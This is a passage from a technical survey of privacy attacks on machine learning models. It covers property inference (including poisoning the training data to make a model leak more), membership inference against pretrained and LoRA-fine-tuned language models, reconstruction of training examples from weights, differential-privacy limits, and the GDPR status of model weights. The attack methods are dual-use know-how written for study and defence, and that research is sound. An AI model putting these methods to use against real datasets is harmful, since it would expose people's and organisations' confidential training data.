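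Some formal definitions do cover aggregate secrets. In the Pufferfish framework, the owner lists pairs of statements that an adversary must not be able to tell apart, along with the assumptions about the data that an adversary might hold. One pair could be "40% of the records are women" and "60% of the records are women". For each pair $s_1$, $s_2$, each assumption θ and each possible output w, the procedure must satisfy

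$$\Pr[A(X) = w \mid s_1, \theta] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[A(X) = w \mid s_2, \theta]$$

and the same with $s_1$ and $s_2$ exchanged. The protected change can involve thousands of records without any growth in the factor. Attribute privacy adapts Pufferfish to properties of a whole dataset or of the distribution behind it. Stating the requirement is easier than meeting it, though. According to Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, the theoretical frameworks for protecting such properties still come without practical versions for machine learning models.

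### Poisoned training data

So far the adversary has only examined the finished model. When several companies pool their data, one of them can also contribute records designed to make the model leak more. *Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) introduced this attack, in which the adversary contributes a fraction p of the training set, using only examples that have the property and giving them all the same label.

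Take a spam filter, and suppose the adversary wants to know whether 30% or 70% of the other companies' emails are negative in tone. The adversary supplies 10% of the data, all negative emails labelled as spam. If t is the share of negative emails in the honest data, and a particular negative email would honestly be spam with probability q, the poisoned data raises this probability to

$$\frac{p + t(1-p)\,q}{p + t(1-p)}$$

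For an email with q = 0.4, the result is 0.56 if t is 30% and 0.48 if t is 70%, so an accurate filter marks the email as spam in the first case but not in the second. The poison has more effect when there are fewer honest negative emails. By querying many such borderline emails, the adversary can recover t from labels alone.

The attack by Chase and colleagues was over 90% accurate on census data and on emails from the energy company Enron when they poisoned 9–10% of the training data. They also tested it on a random feature they added to each record, unrelated to the rest of the data. The white-box attack of Ganju and colleagues was barely better than guessing on this feature, while the poisoning attack was nearly perfect. Differential privacy again gives no guarantee. Chase and colleagues expect it to help only by making the model less accurate, since their attack relies on a good learner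 adapting to its training data.

*SNAP* (Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues, 2022) greatly reduced the computation the attack needs by using the model's confidence as well as its label. With poisoning, the confidence scores for examples with the property form two fairly narrow bell curves, one for each candidate share. The adversary needs at most four shadow models to estimate the curves and place a threshold between them. Poisoning 0.4% of a census training set let the adversary tell with 96% accuracy whether 1% or 3.5% of records had a given property. Eight or fewer poisoned records were enough to tell, with over 95% accuracy, whether the training set contained any records with a given property. These attacks require the ability to poison the training data, so someone who only downloads finished weights cannot use them.

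### Fine-tuned language models

Language models can write new examples that resemble their training data, which allows a simpler attack. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, fine-tuned three open models on 6,500 conversations between patients and doctors, of which 30%, 50% or 70% involved female patients. They then collected 2,000 continuations for each of three prompts, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", and had GPT-4o label the patient's gender. They used the share of women in the continuations to estimate the share in the training data.

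For Llama-3 models trained on the whole conversation, this estimate was off by only about 1 percentage point. When training covered only the doctor's replies, the average error was about 14 points, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Patients usually reveal their gender in the question, which these models had not learned to write. A shadow-model attack had an average error of about 9 points on these same models. It used 35 to 42 shadow models to learn how the frequency of certain words, such as "ovaries", in a model's output varies with the share of women in the training data. This attack was much less accurate when the adversary trained the shadow models from the wrong base model.

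The generation attack also estimated the share of conversations about mental disorders (5.1%) to within 0.6 percentage points on the Llama-3 models trained on whole conversations. It did badly on childbirth, missing the true share of 10.6% by 4.6 points. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3 produced conversations about childbirth only 0.3% of the time, and Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training had suppressed the topic.

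Neither attack reads the weights. Huang and colleagues (2026) describe them as the only attacks shown to work on language models, and propose a defence against both. The owner trains the fine-tuned model further, rewarding outputs that bring the share of women closer to a chosen figure such as 50%. For LLaMA-1 models trained on whole conversations, this raised the generation attack's error from 3.5 points to between 14 and 17, no better than guessing. The word-frequency attack's error rose from 3.3 points to only 7 or 8, so it still revealed some information. The defence controls what the model writes and doesn't aim to remove the trace of the original data from the weights, and Huang and colleagues did not test it against an adversary who reads the weights.

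### Whether an aggregate fact can do harm

Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, doubts that inferring properties of the training data is a serious privacy problem. He defines a privacy breach as linking a record to a person or learning a confidential fact about that person. Learning that most of the faces in a training set belonged to white men does neither, though it may embarrass the model's producer. Finding out a particular patient's diagnosis requires a different attack, such as testing whether the training set contains that patient's record with each possible diagnosis. He makes an exception for training data from one person, such as health measurements on a smartphone, because a property of that dataset is also a property of that person.

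Huang and colleagues accept the distinction but argue that an aggregate can be confidential even when it identifies nobody. A customer-service model could reveal that a company mainly serves people on low incomes. A hospital with many HIV patients might want to keep that private to avoid stigma, which could also affect patients whom no attacker has identified. Chase and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that reveals that a company's internal emails turned negative near the end of a financial quarter, a possible sign of poor results.

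The disagreement is partly about the word "privacy", since Domingo-Ferrer concedes that producers may not want these facts known. His argument is strongest against treating every released model as a release of personal data, which he thinks European regulation comes close to doing. It is a weaker reason to ignore property inference, because companies and groups can be harmed even if no individual record is exposed. Hiding aggregate properties can also do harm. Huang and colleagues (2026) warn that their defence could let a model owner conceal demographic bias in the training data, which an outside auditor would want to find.

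## Membership inference: testing whether one record was in the training set

An attacker targeting one person, rather than a whole dataset, can start by testing whether that person's record was in the training set. The attacker already has the record or a good guess at it. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) note in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that in most cases the answer does little harm on its own. Researchers measure membership leakage mainly because a model that leaks membership may also leak other information.

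Domingo-Ferrer adds that a person can often plausibly deny that their record was in the training set. If the attacker knows only a neighbour's age, job and postcode, a matching training record could belong to someone else with the same details, unless the training set covers the whole population. This objection is much weaker for a long medical letter, which no two people share.

### Loss and likelihood ratios

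The simplest test computes the model's loss on the record and classifies the record as a member if the loss is below a threshold. This works because training lowers the loss on the training examples, often by more than on new ones. *Parameters or Privacy* (2022) points out that if training drives the training loss to exactly zero, a record's loss alone is enough to determine membership.

In a well-trained model, however, the effect of membership is small compared with the differences between records. A cliché has a low loss whether or not it was in the training data, and a string of random digits usually has a high one. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, corrects for this with shadow models, usually called reference models in this setting:

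1. Train many reference models, each on a random half of a pool of data. For any record in the pool, about half of the models have seen it.
2. Compute the record's loss under every reference model, and fit one normal curve to the losses from models that saw the record and another to the rest.
3. Compute the target model's loss ℓ on the record, and divide the height of the first curve at ℓ by the height of the second:

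$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\ell;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\ell;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

Suppose a difficult record has an average loss of 2.0 under models that saw it and 2.6 under models that didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. If the target's loss is 2.1, the likelihood ratio Λ is about 20, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easy record with averages of 1.0 and 1.1 and the same standard deviation, a target loss of 1.1 gives Λ ≈ 0.9, which is slight evidence against membership. The simple loss test would rank the easy record as more likely to be a member because its loss is lower.

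### True positives at a low false-positive rate

Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in the training set. One test flags 60% of members (its true-positive rate) and 40% of non-members (its false-positive rate), so it flags 60 members and 3,960 non-members. Another test flags 10% of members and 0.1% of non-members, so it flags 10 members and about 10 non-members. If members and non-members are weighted equally, the first test is 60% accurate and the second 55%. But only about 1.5% of the people flagged by the first test are members, barely more than the 1% of all people tested, compared with about half of those flagged by the second.

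Many papers summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. AUC averages over all false-positive rates, so it can hide poor detection at low ones. In one of Suri and colleagues' experiments, the simple loss test had an AUC of 0.67 but found none of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Whether the weights reveal more than the loss

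Both tests need only the loss, which anyone can compute from the model's output probabilities. In 2019, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr also gave a meta-classifier the target model's gradients and internal activations. According to Suri and colleagues, it did not do significantly better than a test based on the loss. Also in 2019, Sablayrolles and colleagues offered a proof that no test could do significantly better than a loss-based one.

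Their argument treats training as a random process that produces weights w with probability

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i} m_i\,\ell(w, z_i)\right)$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if record $z_i$ was in the training set and 0 otherwise, and T sets the amount of randomness. By Bayes' theorem, the best test for $z_1$ depends on the ratio between the probability of w if $z_1$ was in the training set and its probability if it wasn't. For any given set of other records, their losses appear in both probabilities and cancel out. The logarithm of the ratio is $-\ell(w, z_1)/T$ plus a term that doesn't depend on w. The target's weights therefore matter only through the loss on $z_1$, and reference models can help to estimate the other term.

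The cancellation depends entirely on the assumed formula for p(w). Suri and colleagues object that this formula describes a special training method, with deliberately added noise and a learning rate that shrinks to zero. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, takes steps of a substantial size and stops after a finite number of them. They instead assume that training has settled near a minimum of the loss, around which the weights keep moving because each batch is different. Adding a record to the training set shifts the minimum slightly, so the test can ask which of the two minima the weights are closer to. Without a penalty on large weights, their score is

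$$\frac{\ell(w, z_1)}{1+\mu} - \frac{n}{\lambda}\left(\lVert w - w_1^*\rVert^2 - \lVert w - w_0^*\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $w_1^*$ is the minimum with the record, $w_0^*$ is the minimum without it, n is the number of records, λ is the learning rate, and μ is the momentum, the fraction of each step that carries over into the next. Finding the two minima would require retraining, so Suri and colleagues estimate the distances with the approximation $w - w^* \approx H^{-1}\nabla L(w)$. ∇L(w) is the gradient of the training loss at w, and H is the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives, which describes its curvature. Computing either the gradient or the Hessian requires the weights.

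The table compares this test with the other two on small networks. Each cell gives the AUC, followed by the share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Data | Loss | LiRA | Gradients and curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 0.53, 0.0% | 0.64, 1.0% | 0.70, 7.5% |
| Odd or even digits | 0.50, 0.1% | 0.57, 0.6% | 0.54, 0.5% |
| Clothing images | 0.51, 0.1% | 0.58, 0.6% | 0.59, 0.9% |
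| Shopping records, larger network and less data | 0.67, 0.0% | 0.84, 9.1% | 0.69, 0.2% |

The poor result in the last row is partly due to the small constant that must be added to H's eigenvalues to invert it. A larger constant raised the result to 0.77 and 12.1%, but Suri and colleagues don't know how to choose the constant before running the audit.

Suri and colleagues' test also requires the person running it to know all the other training records, which LiRA doesn't. On the smaller shopping dataset, the test found 19% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This fell to 4% when the test could use only 90% of the other records, and with 20% of them it did no better than guessing. To check whether the extra knowledge explained their test's advantage, they gave the same knowledge to a loss-based test, which reached an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.79 for theirs. However, the loss-based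 test also did worse than ordinary LiRA (0.77), so it may not have used the knowledge well.

The tests often find different members, which is better evidence that the weights hold extra information. At a false-positive rate of 30%, LiRA and the gradient test each found about 65% of members, but they gave the same answer for only 44% of them. Two independent tests with these success rates would agree on about 54%.

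The proof by Sablayrolles and colleagues does not cover networks as people train them in practice, but Suri and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how much an attacker gains from the weights. Their proof also relies on idealised assumptions, such as that removing one record leaves the curvature unchanged. For now, their test suits a model's owner, who has the training data and may not want to set any aside for reference models. Its use on large models is doubtful, since the Hessian of a 7-billion-parameter model would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. Approximations avoid storing the Hessian, but they took 85 seconds per record even on a small network.

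### Pretraining data

Earlier studies reported AUCs of around 0.8 for detecting text in the pretraining data of language models. Many took their non-members from texts published after the model's training cut-off. A test can separate such texts from members by their date or subject, even if it cannot detect membership itself. When researchers drew members and non-members from the same source, the same tests often did barely better than guessing.

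Those tests avoided the compute needed to train reference models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a stronger test would succeed. It trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text and ran LiRA with 128 reference models per attack. With one pass through the data and about 20 tokens (word pieces) per parameter, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model. It was just under 0.7 for the model with 85 million parameters and 0.55 for the largest.

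Even a high score was weak evidence about a single document. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as the likeliest members of one model's training set, 713 were members, compared with about 500 for a random choice. Many results for individual texts could also flip between training runs when only the random seed changed. Such a score is not enough for a rights holder to show that a developer used a particular article, and an outsider would not have the 128 reference models needed to compute it.

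Pretrained models have little capacity to memorize each training example. Hayes and colleagues trained a 140-million-parameter model on about 7 million texts of about 400 tokens each. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, it could store at most about 70 bits per text. Membership inference is easier when the model sees each text more than once. On a 44-million-parameter model, it had an AUC of 0.62 after one pass through the dataset, and 0.74 when Hayes and colleagues instead trained the model for two passes over half the data. Larger models were also more vulnerable when the dataset stayed the same size.

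### Fine-tunes and LoRA adapters

Fine-tuning often involves a few thousand examples and several passes. The attacker also gets a reference model for free, because the base model has never seen the fine-tuning data, apart from any that was already in its pretraining corpus. Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, use it to calibrate the loss test:

$$\text{score}(x) = \ell_{\text{base}}(x) - \ell_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)$$

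A large score means fine-tuning made the text much more predictable. Ran and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B with LoRA for three passes over 8,000 to 10,000 news items, chatbot conversations or medical exam questions. They compared 512 random members with 512 random non-members from the same source. Their best test uses the tokens with the lowest predicted probability relative to the other tokens the model could have predicted at the same point.

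| Test | News | Conversations | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Loss, with base model | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Size of the gradient on the adapter | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Least likely tokens | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Least likely tokens, with base model | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

After ten passes over the training data, the best AUC approached 1.0, but by then the models had overfitted and did worse on new text. The main results are all AUCs, which don't show how many people an attacker could identify with confidence, and 512 non-members are too few to measure that at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The gradient test, the only one in the table that uses the model's internals, barely improved on the simple loss. Having an adapter's weights helped here mainly because an attacker could run the adapter and its base model and get exact probabilities.

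*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* uses random text to measure how much room adapters have for such traces. On a small model, adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. At 2 bits per parameter, the rank-4 adapters that Ran and colleagues attacked could store about 2,000 bits per training example, nearly 30 times as much as in the pretraining case.

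The position of the adapter also matters. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, adapters on the feed-forward (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, stored over four times as much per parameter as adapters on the attention layers, which combine information across tokens. The membership results partly match this. On the news data, Ran and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.74 against adapters on two of the three feed-forward matrices, but only 0.59 against adapters on the third, close to the 0.60 they reached against adapters on the attention inputs.

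Capacity is only an upper limit, and ordinary fine-tuning may use very little of it. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, an adapter with 2.2 million parameters, trained on 2,000 addition problems, stored only about 193 bits specific to those problems. But when the training data contained secrets, in the form of random eight-digit identifiers with 26.4 bits of information each, the adapter stored 4.5 bits of each identifier that appeared once and 18.9 bits of each that appeared four times. At 18.9 bits, the model gives the correct identifier a probability of roughly 1 in 180, compared with 1 in 90 million for a random guess.

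These figures are for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on the answers. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards the model's own answers when they are correct, the adapter stored none of the secrets. The model almost never guessed a secret, so it was almost never rewarded. On the addition problems, where the model often produced the right answer, GRPO left a trace of about 57 bits.

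### The limit set by differential privacy

Differential privacy gives no useful guarantee for the share of women in a dataset, but it directly limits membership inference. Take R in the definition to be the set of models for which a test answers "member". The probability of R when the record was in the training data is the true-positive rate, and its probability when another record took its place is the false-positive rate. The definition then becomes

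$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$$

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, ignoring the tiny δ, a test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can find at most 0.27% of members. This limit holds for every test, including one that reads the weights and knows all the other records, so the dispute over white-box access doesn't affect it. But the limit weakens when a secret is repeated. If it appears in 16 records, the maximum ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate rises from about 2.7 to nearly 9 million.

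At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000 even for one record, so differential privacy guarantees very little. In practice the noise still helped. Ran and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 with differential privacy at ε = 10, and none of their tests had an AUC above 0.54. A better test might identify training records more accurately, since the guarantee at this setting doesn't rule that out. On the news data, differential privacy also raised the loss on new text from 1.10 to 1.22 and made training take 31 times as long.

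Ran and colleagues consider this impractical and suggest dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step. A dropout rate of 95% lowered the best AUC by up to 0.15 with little effect on the model's performance. Dropout does not guarantee protection against other tests.

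## Reconstructing training examples from finished weights

A reconstruction attack tries to produce training examples from a model's weights, without the candidate record that a membership test requires. Algebra alone can't separate the training steps that add up to a weight matrix. For certain networks, however, long training leads to weights that satisfy a simpler equation with one term per training example, and an attacker can search for examples that fit it.

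### Why long training leaves a simpler sum

A network can sort inputs into two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, by outputting a single number Φ(θ; x), where x is the input and θ is the list of all the network's weights. The sign of Φ gives the predicted class, so the product q = yΦ is positive when the prediction is right. The usual loss, log(1 + e^(−q)), falls as q grows but never reaches zero. So even after the network classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights, and only their direction converges.

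Each example contributes to a training step roughly in proportion to e^(−q). If q is 10 for one example and 12 for another, the first contributes about 7 times as much. Once the weights have grown enough to double both values, the first contributes about 55 times as much. Eventually almost all the change in the weights comes from the examples "on the margin", meaning those closest to the boundary between the classes.

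Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, build their attack on a theorem by Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) that makes this precise. It covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. (Doubling the weights of a three-layer network without added constants multiplies its output by eight.) With infinitely small training steps, the direction of the weights converges to a stationary point of this problem:

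$$\min_\theta \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,\Phi(\theta; x_i) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i$$

Researchers call this tendency an implicit bias, because nothing in the loss asks for small weights or a wide margin. At a stationary point, every training example has a multiplier $\lambda_i$ such that

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \qquad \lambda_i = 0 \ \text{ unless } \ y_i\,\Phi(\theta; x_i) = 1$$

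Together with the constraints, these are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. Unlike the terms in the sum over training steps, these gradients all come from the final network, which the attacker has, and each example appears only once. But examples off the margin have a multiplier of zero, so the attack can't be expected to recover them.

### The smallest case

For a linear classifier without an added constant, Φ is w·x and its gradient with respect to w is x. Suppose w = (0.5, 0) and there is one margin point, with label 1. The conditions are then w = λx and w·x = 1. The first condition makes x a multiple of w, and the second makes it w divided by its squared length, so x = (0.5, 0)/0.25 = (2, 0) and the multiplier λ is 0.25.

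Recovery is not unique with two margin points of the same class, because there are six unknowns (four coordinates and two multipliers) but only four equations, two from w = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ and one from each margin condition. For example, the points (2, 1) and (2, −1) solve the equations with multipliers of 1/8, and so do (2, 100) and (2, −100).

A linear classifier has only as many weights as an example has coordinates, so it gives too few equations to solve for the training examples. A larger network with p weights gives p equations, while n examples of d numbers each have n(d + 1) unknowns, counting one multiplier per example. The main network of Haim and colleagues has about 4.1 million parameters and takes small colour photographs of 3,072 numbers each, so a training set of 500 photographs has about 1.5 million unknowns. Having more equations than unknowns makes recovery plausible but doesn't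 guarantee a unique solution, because some of the equations may be redundant.

### Searching for the examples

Haim and colleagues turn the conditions into a search:

1. Start with m random images and a random multiplier for each. Choose m to be at least twice the size of the training set, and label half the images 1 and half −1.
2. Compute a loss that measures how badly the images fit the weights: $\lVert\theta - \sum_i \lambda_i y_i \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)\rVert^2$, plus penalties for negative multipliers and for pixel values outside the valid range.
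3. Leave the network's weights alone and adjust the images and multipliers by gradient descent, for 100,000 steps.
4. Repeat this about 100 times with different settings, and keep all the resulting images as candidates.

The attack leaves out the margin conditions because the weights keep growing during training, so the attacker doesn't know the scale of the margin. Surplus candidate images can end up as duplicates or as noise with a tiny multiplier.

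Haim and colleagues first tried the search on 20 points on a circle and recovered all of them, with some noise. They then applied the search to three-layer networks trained on 500 images, either photographs of animals and vehicles from the CIFAR-10 collection or handwritten digits from MNIST. From each network they recovered dozens of recognisable training images. A search for inputs that maximise or minimise the network's output produced only blurry class averages. In the first layer, at most 3 or 4 of the 1,000 neurons had incoming weights that resembled a training image.

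The set-up favoured the attack. Training ran for a million passes over the data and started with first-layer weights close to zero. Training for 10,000 passes left similar traces, but standard starting weights gave visibly worse reconstructions. Haim and colleagues also picked out the good candidates by comparing them with the real training images, which an attacker doesn't have. Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reconstruction Attacks with the Neural Tangent Kernel and Dataset Distillation*, called the attack brittle. They couldn't reproduce it reliably without careful tuning, and they judged over 70% of the reconstructions to be poor.

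### Weight decay and more classes

Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, found that a very common training option removes the need for unusual starting weights. Weight decay adds a penalty of $\tfrac{c}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss to keep the weights small. When training converges, the gradient of the total is zero, which rearranges to

$$\theta = -\frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial \Phi}\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$$

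where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example i. This has the same form as the KKT equation, so the same search works. But it doesn't rely on the maximum-margin theorem, and it holds for losses such as squared error too. Examples with a high loss have large coefficients, and these were the easiest to reconstruct. Weight decay also made the attack work on a small convolutional network, on which Haim and colleagues had failed.

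Buzaglo and colleagues counted a reconstruction as good if its SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical images, was at least 0.4 against a training image. At that level, pairs began to look alike to them. A network trained on 500 photographs in two classes yielded 40 good reconstructions, and one trained on 500 photographs in ten classes yielded 101. The researchers suggest that more classes put more examples on a margin. However, the ten-class network classified only 32% of new photographs correctly.

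Reconstructing more images took a wider network, as the equation count predicts. Buzaglo and colleagues reconstructed all of a ten-image training set from networks with hidden layers of just over 10 neurons, or 50 with squared-error loss. With 500 images, they recovered at most 8% of the set, even from layers of 1,000 neurons. To recover some images from a network trained on 5,000, they had to make its layers 10,000 neurons wide.

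### Starting from the weight delta

The attack by Loo and colleagues doesn't require training to converge, but the attacker must have the weights from before training as well as after. It relies on the behaviour of very wide networks, whose weights move so little in training that a straight-line approximation around the starting weights $\theta_0$ describes them well. Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel regime. Under squared-error loss, the change in the weights is then

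$$\Delta\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta_0; x_i)$$

and the attacker searches for the inputs $x_i$ and coefficients $\alpha_i$ as before. Loo and colleagues proved that for an infinitely wide network, a perfect fit recovers the complete training set, provided that all the examples have the same length as vectors.

The experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 256 to 4,096 neurons and training sets of 20 to 500 images. The best reconstructions from the widest networks matched the originals except for slight noise. Narrower networks allowed fewer images to be recovered. With 200 images of digits and 1,024 neurons per layer, reconstruction quality dropped sharply after about the 80th image. Unusual images were easier to recover than typical ones.

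People who train networks from scratch rarely publish the random starting weights. When a public model is fine-tuned, however, the starting weights are those of the base model, and Δθ is the weight delta. Loo and colleagues reconstructed training images from ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, after fine-tuning it on one to five images per class. Because these training sets are very small, the result may not extend to a language model fine-tuned on thousands of texts.

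*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) develops the same idea. For any set of candidate inputs, it computes the part of Δθ that no combination of their gradients could produce, then adjusts the inputs to shrink that part, so it doesn't need to search for the coefficients. It uses the trained network's gradients and claims guarantees for networks of realistic width, but it still assumes squared-error loss and examples of equal length.

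### Transfer learning

Many developers of specialised image classifiers use a large public model, the backbone, to turn each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding, then train only a small classifier on the embeddings. Oz, Yehudai and colleagues (2024) attacked such classifiers in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning*. Each classifier had one hidden layer of 500 neurons and was trained with weight decay on 100 photographs, either of food or of animals and plants. All but one of the two-class models were over 95% accurate on new photographs, so these were useful classifiers.

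The search works as before but recovers embeddings of 768 numbers instead of pixels. To turn an embedding into a picture, Oz and colleagues look for an image whose embedding points in the same direction, which takes about 30 minutes on a GPU. The search leaves at least 25,000 candidate embeddings, and converting that many would take one GPU about 17 months.

Candidates that match a real training photograph tend to cluster together. Oz and colleagues sorted 25,000 candidates into 1,000 clusters, averaged the embeddings in each of the 45 largest, and converted only those averages into images. Many of the images clearly resembled particular training photographs, even though the procedure didn't use the training set. This largely answers the objection that earlier demonstrations relied on the original images to find their successes. However, the quality depends heavily on the backbone. With CLIP,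 a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions, some reconstructions showed the same kind of object as the original but otherwise didn't match it.

Reconstruction didn't require excessive training either. The number of recoverable examples levelled off after about 2,000 steps, while accuracy on new photographs was still rising. Oz and colleagues recovered some embeddings from training sets of up to 2,000 photographs, but had little success with classifiers with a single linear layer. A two-class classifier of this type has about as many weights as one embedding has numbers, as in the smallest case above. Developers could therefore protect their data by using linear classifiers, using larger training sets or training without weight decay, but some of these choices may reduce accuracy.

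### Reconstructor networks

In 2022, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes adapted the shadow-model method to train a network that takes a model's weights and outputs a training record instead of a yes-or-no answer. The attacker collects records that resemble the unknown training record and trains each shadow model on one of them plus the rest of the target model's training set. The attacker then trains this network, called a reconstructor, to output the added record from each shadow model's weights, and applies it to the target model's weights.

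The attacker needs the target's complete training set except for one record, an assumption that Buzaglo and colleagues consider unrealistic. A linear classifier that computes w·x + b shows how this knowledge helps. When training has converged, the gradients from all the records and any penalty add up to zero. The attacker can compute every term except the one for the unknown record x, so subtraction gives that term. Its entries are g·x for the weights and g for the constant b, where g is an unknown number, so dividing the weight entries by g gives x without a search. For example, if the entries are (−0.6, −0.3) and −0.3, the record is (2, 1).

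Few real attackers know every training record but one, so the assumption is better suited to a stress test by the model's owner, who has the data. It also matches the adversary in the definition of differential privacy, which limits reconstruction. If the best guess without the model would be right with probability κ, no attack on an ε-differentially private model can succeed with probability above $e^{\varepsilon}\kappa$. For a random eight-digit number, κ is 1 in 100 million, so even at ε = 10 the attacker has at most about a 0.02% chance of recovering it. Differential privacy can therefore prevent attackers from reconstructing hard-to-guess records even when there is too little noise to hide whether a record was in the training set.

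### When different data fits the same weights

Haim and colleagues said they didn't know why their search found real training images, since nothing guaranteed a unique solution. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that for networks with one hidden layer, the solution is generally not unique, however many weights the network has.

This happens because, as long as the same neurons are active (output a positive value), every entry of such a network's gradient is a constant plus a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. Two training examples with the same label and the same active neurons therefore affect the KKT equation only through λ₁ + λ₂ and λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂. An attacker can replace them with their average, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, and get an equally good fit by giving it the multiplier λ₁ + λ₂. The attacker can also split one example into two that lie on opposite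 sides of it, as (2, 0) splits into (2, 100) and (2, −100) in the linear case.

A split must keep the same neurons active, which usually limits how far apart the two halves can be. But the KKT equation makes each neuron's incoming weights a weighted sum of training inputs, so moving an example at right angles to all the training inputs doesn't affect any neuron, and the halves can be any distance apart in that direction. In MNIST, a corner pixel that is black in every training digit provides such a direction. Setting it to 1,000 in one copy of a digit and −1,000 in another would satisfy the equation exactly. Anyone who knows the valid range of pixel values would reject both copies, which is the kind of prior knowledge Refael and colleagues have in mind.

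To test how much the search relies on it, they trained a network on 500 random points at distance 1 from the origin, in 784 dimensions, and started the search at various distances. The final loss was always between 330 and 332, but searches that started further out ended further from the training points. They also added a constant to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 training images without adjusting the search. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions vaguely resembled only a few training images, and with a shift of 5, they resembled none. The failed reconstructions looked like averages of several training images, as the merging result predicts.

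These results show that a good fit doesn't prove a reconstruction is real. Refael and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Runkel and colleagues, in which the search produced plausible images that were not in the training set. An attacker would have trouble telling such images from real training examples.

They are less convincing as reassurance. Almost any attacker knows that pixel values in photographs lie between black and white, and Oz and colleagues succeeded with random starting points, varying their scale from run to run. Refael and colleagues suggest shifting the training data by a secret amount, but concede that an attacker might infer the shift from the model. Whoever runs the model also has to apply the same shift to new inputs, so a published model would normally include the shift.

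Refael et al. also conclude that longer training makes a network safer, because closer convergence to the KKT conditions permits wider splits. But Haim et al. and Oz et al. both found that more training gave more or better reconstructions. Both results can be right, because the theorem concerns which false solutions exist, while the experiments concern where a search from a sensible starting point ends up. The experiments are the better guide for estimating the risk.

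*Data Reconstruction* (2026) agrees that the KKT equation does not guarantee recovery of the true examples, especially when prior knowledge is weak. It adds that having far more equations than unknowns, which helps in principle, makes the search sensitive to its settings in practice. In *ImpMIA* (2025), the attacker already has a pool of real records and uses the KKT equation to decide which of them were in the training set, instead of searching over images. According to *ImpMIA*, reconstruction attacks in this line of work have succeeded only on training sets of up to a few thousand examples, and mostly on simple fully connected networks.

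### Whether weights are personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people but not to anonymous information. If someone can reconstruct a patient's photograph from a model, the weights may themselves be personal data, in which case publishing them would need a legal basis.

Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, when an AI model counts as anonymous. The EDPB (2024) replied in Opinion 28/2024. Varytimidou, a data protection lawyer, quotes its central finding that models trained with personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous", so regulators have to decide case by case.

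Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models* summarises the test for whether a model is anonymous. It must be very unlikely that anyone could identify, directly or indirectly, the people whose data went into the model, or extract their data through queries. The law firm Slaughter and May adds that regulators should assess the likelihood of extraction using older European guidance on anonymisation, whose criteria include whether a person can be singled out. The EDPB opinion interprets the GDPR for regulators but doesn't amend it, and the courts have the final say on what the GDPR means.

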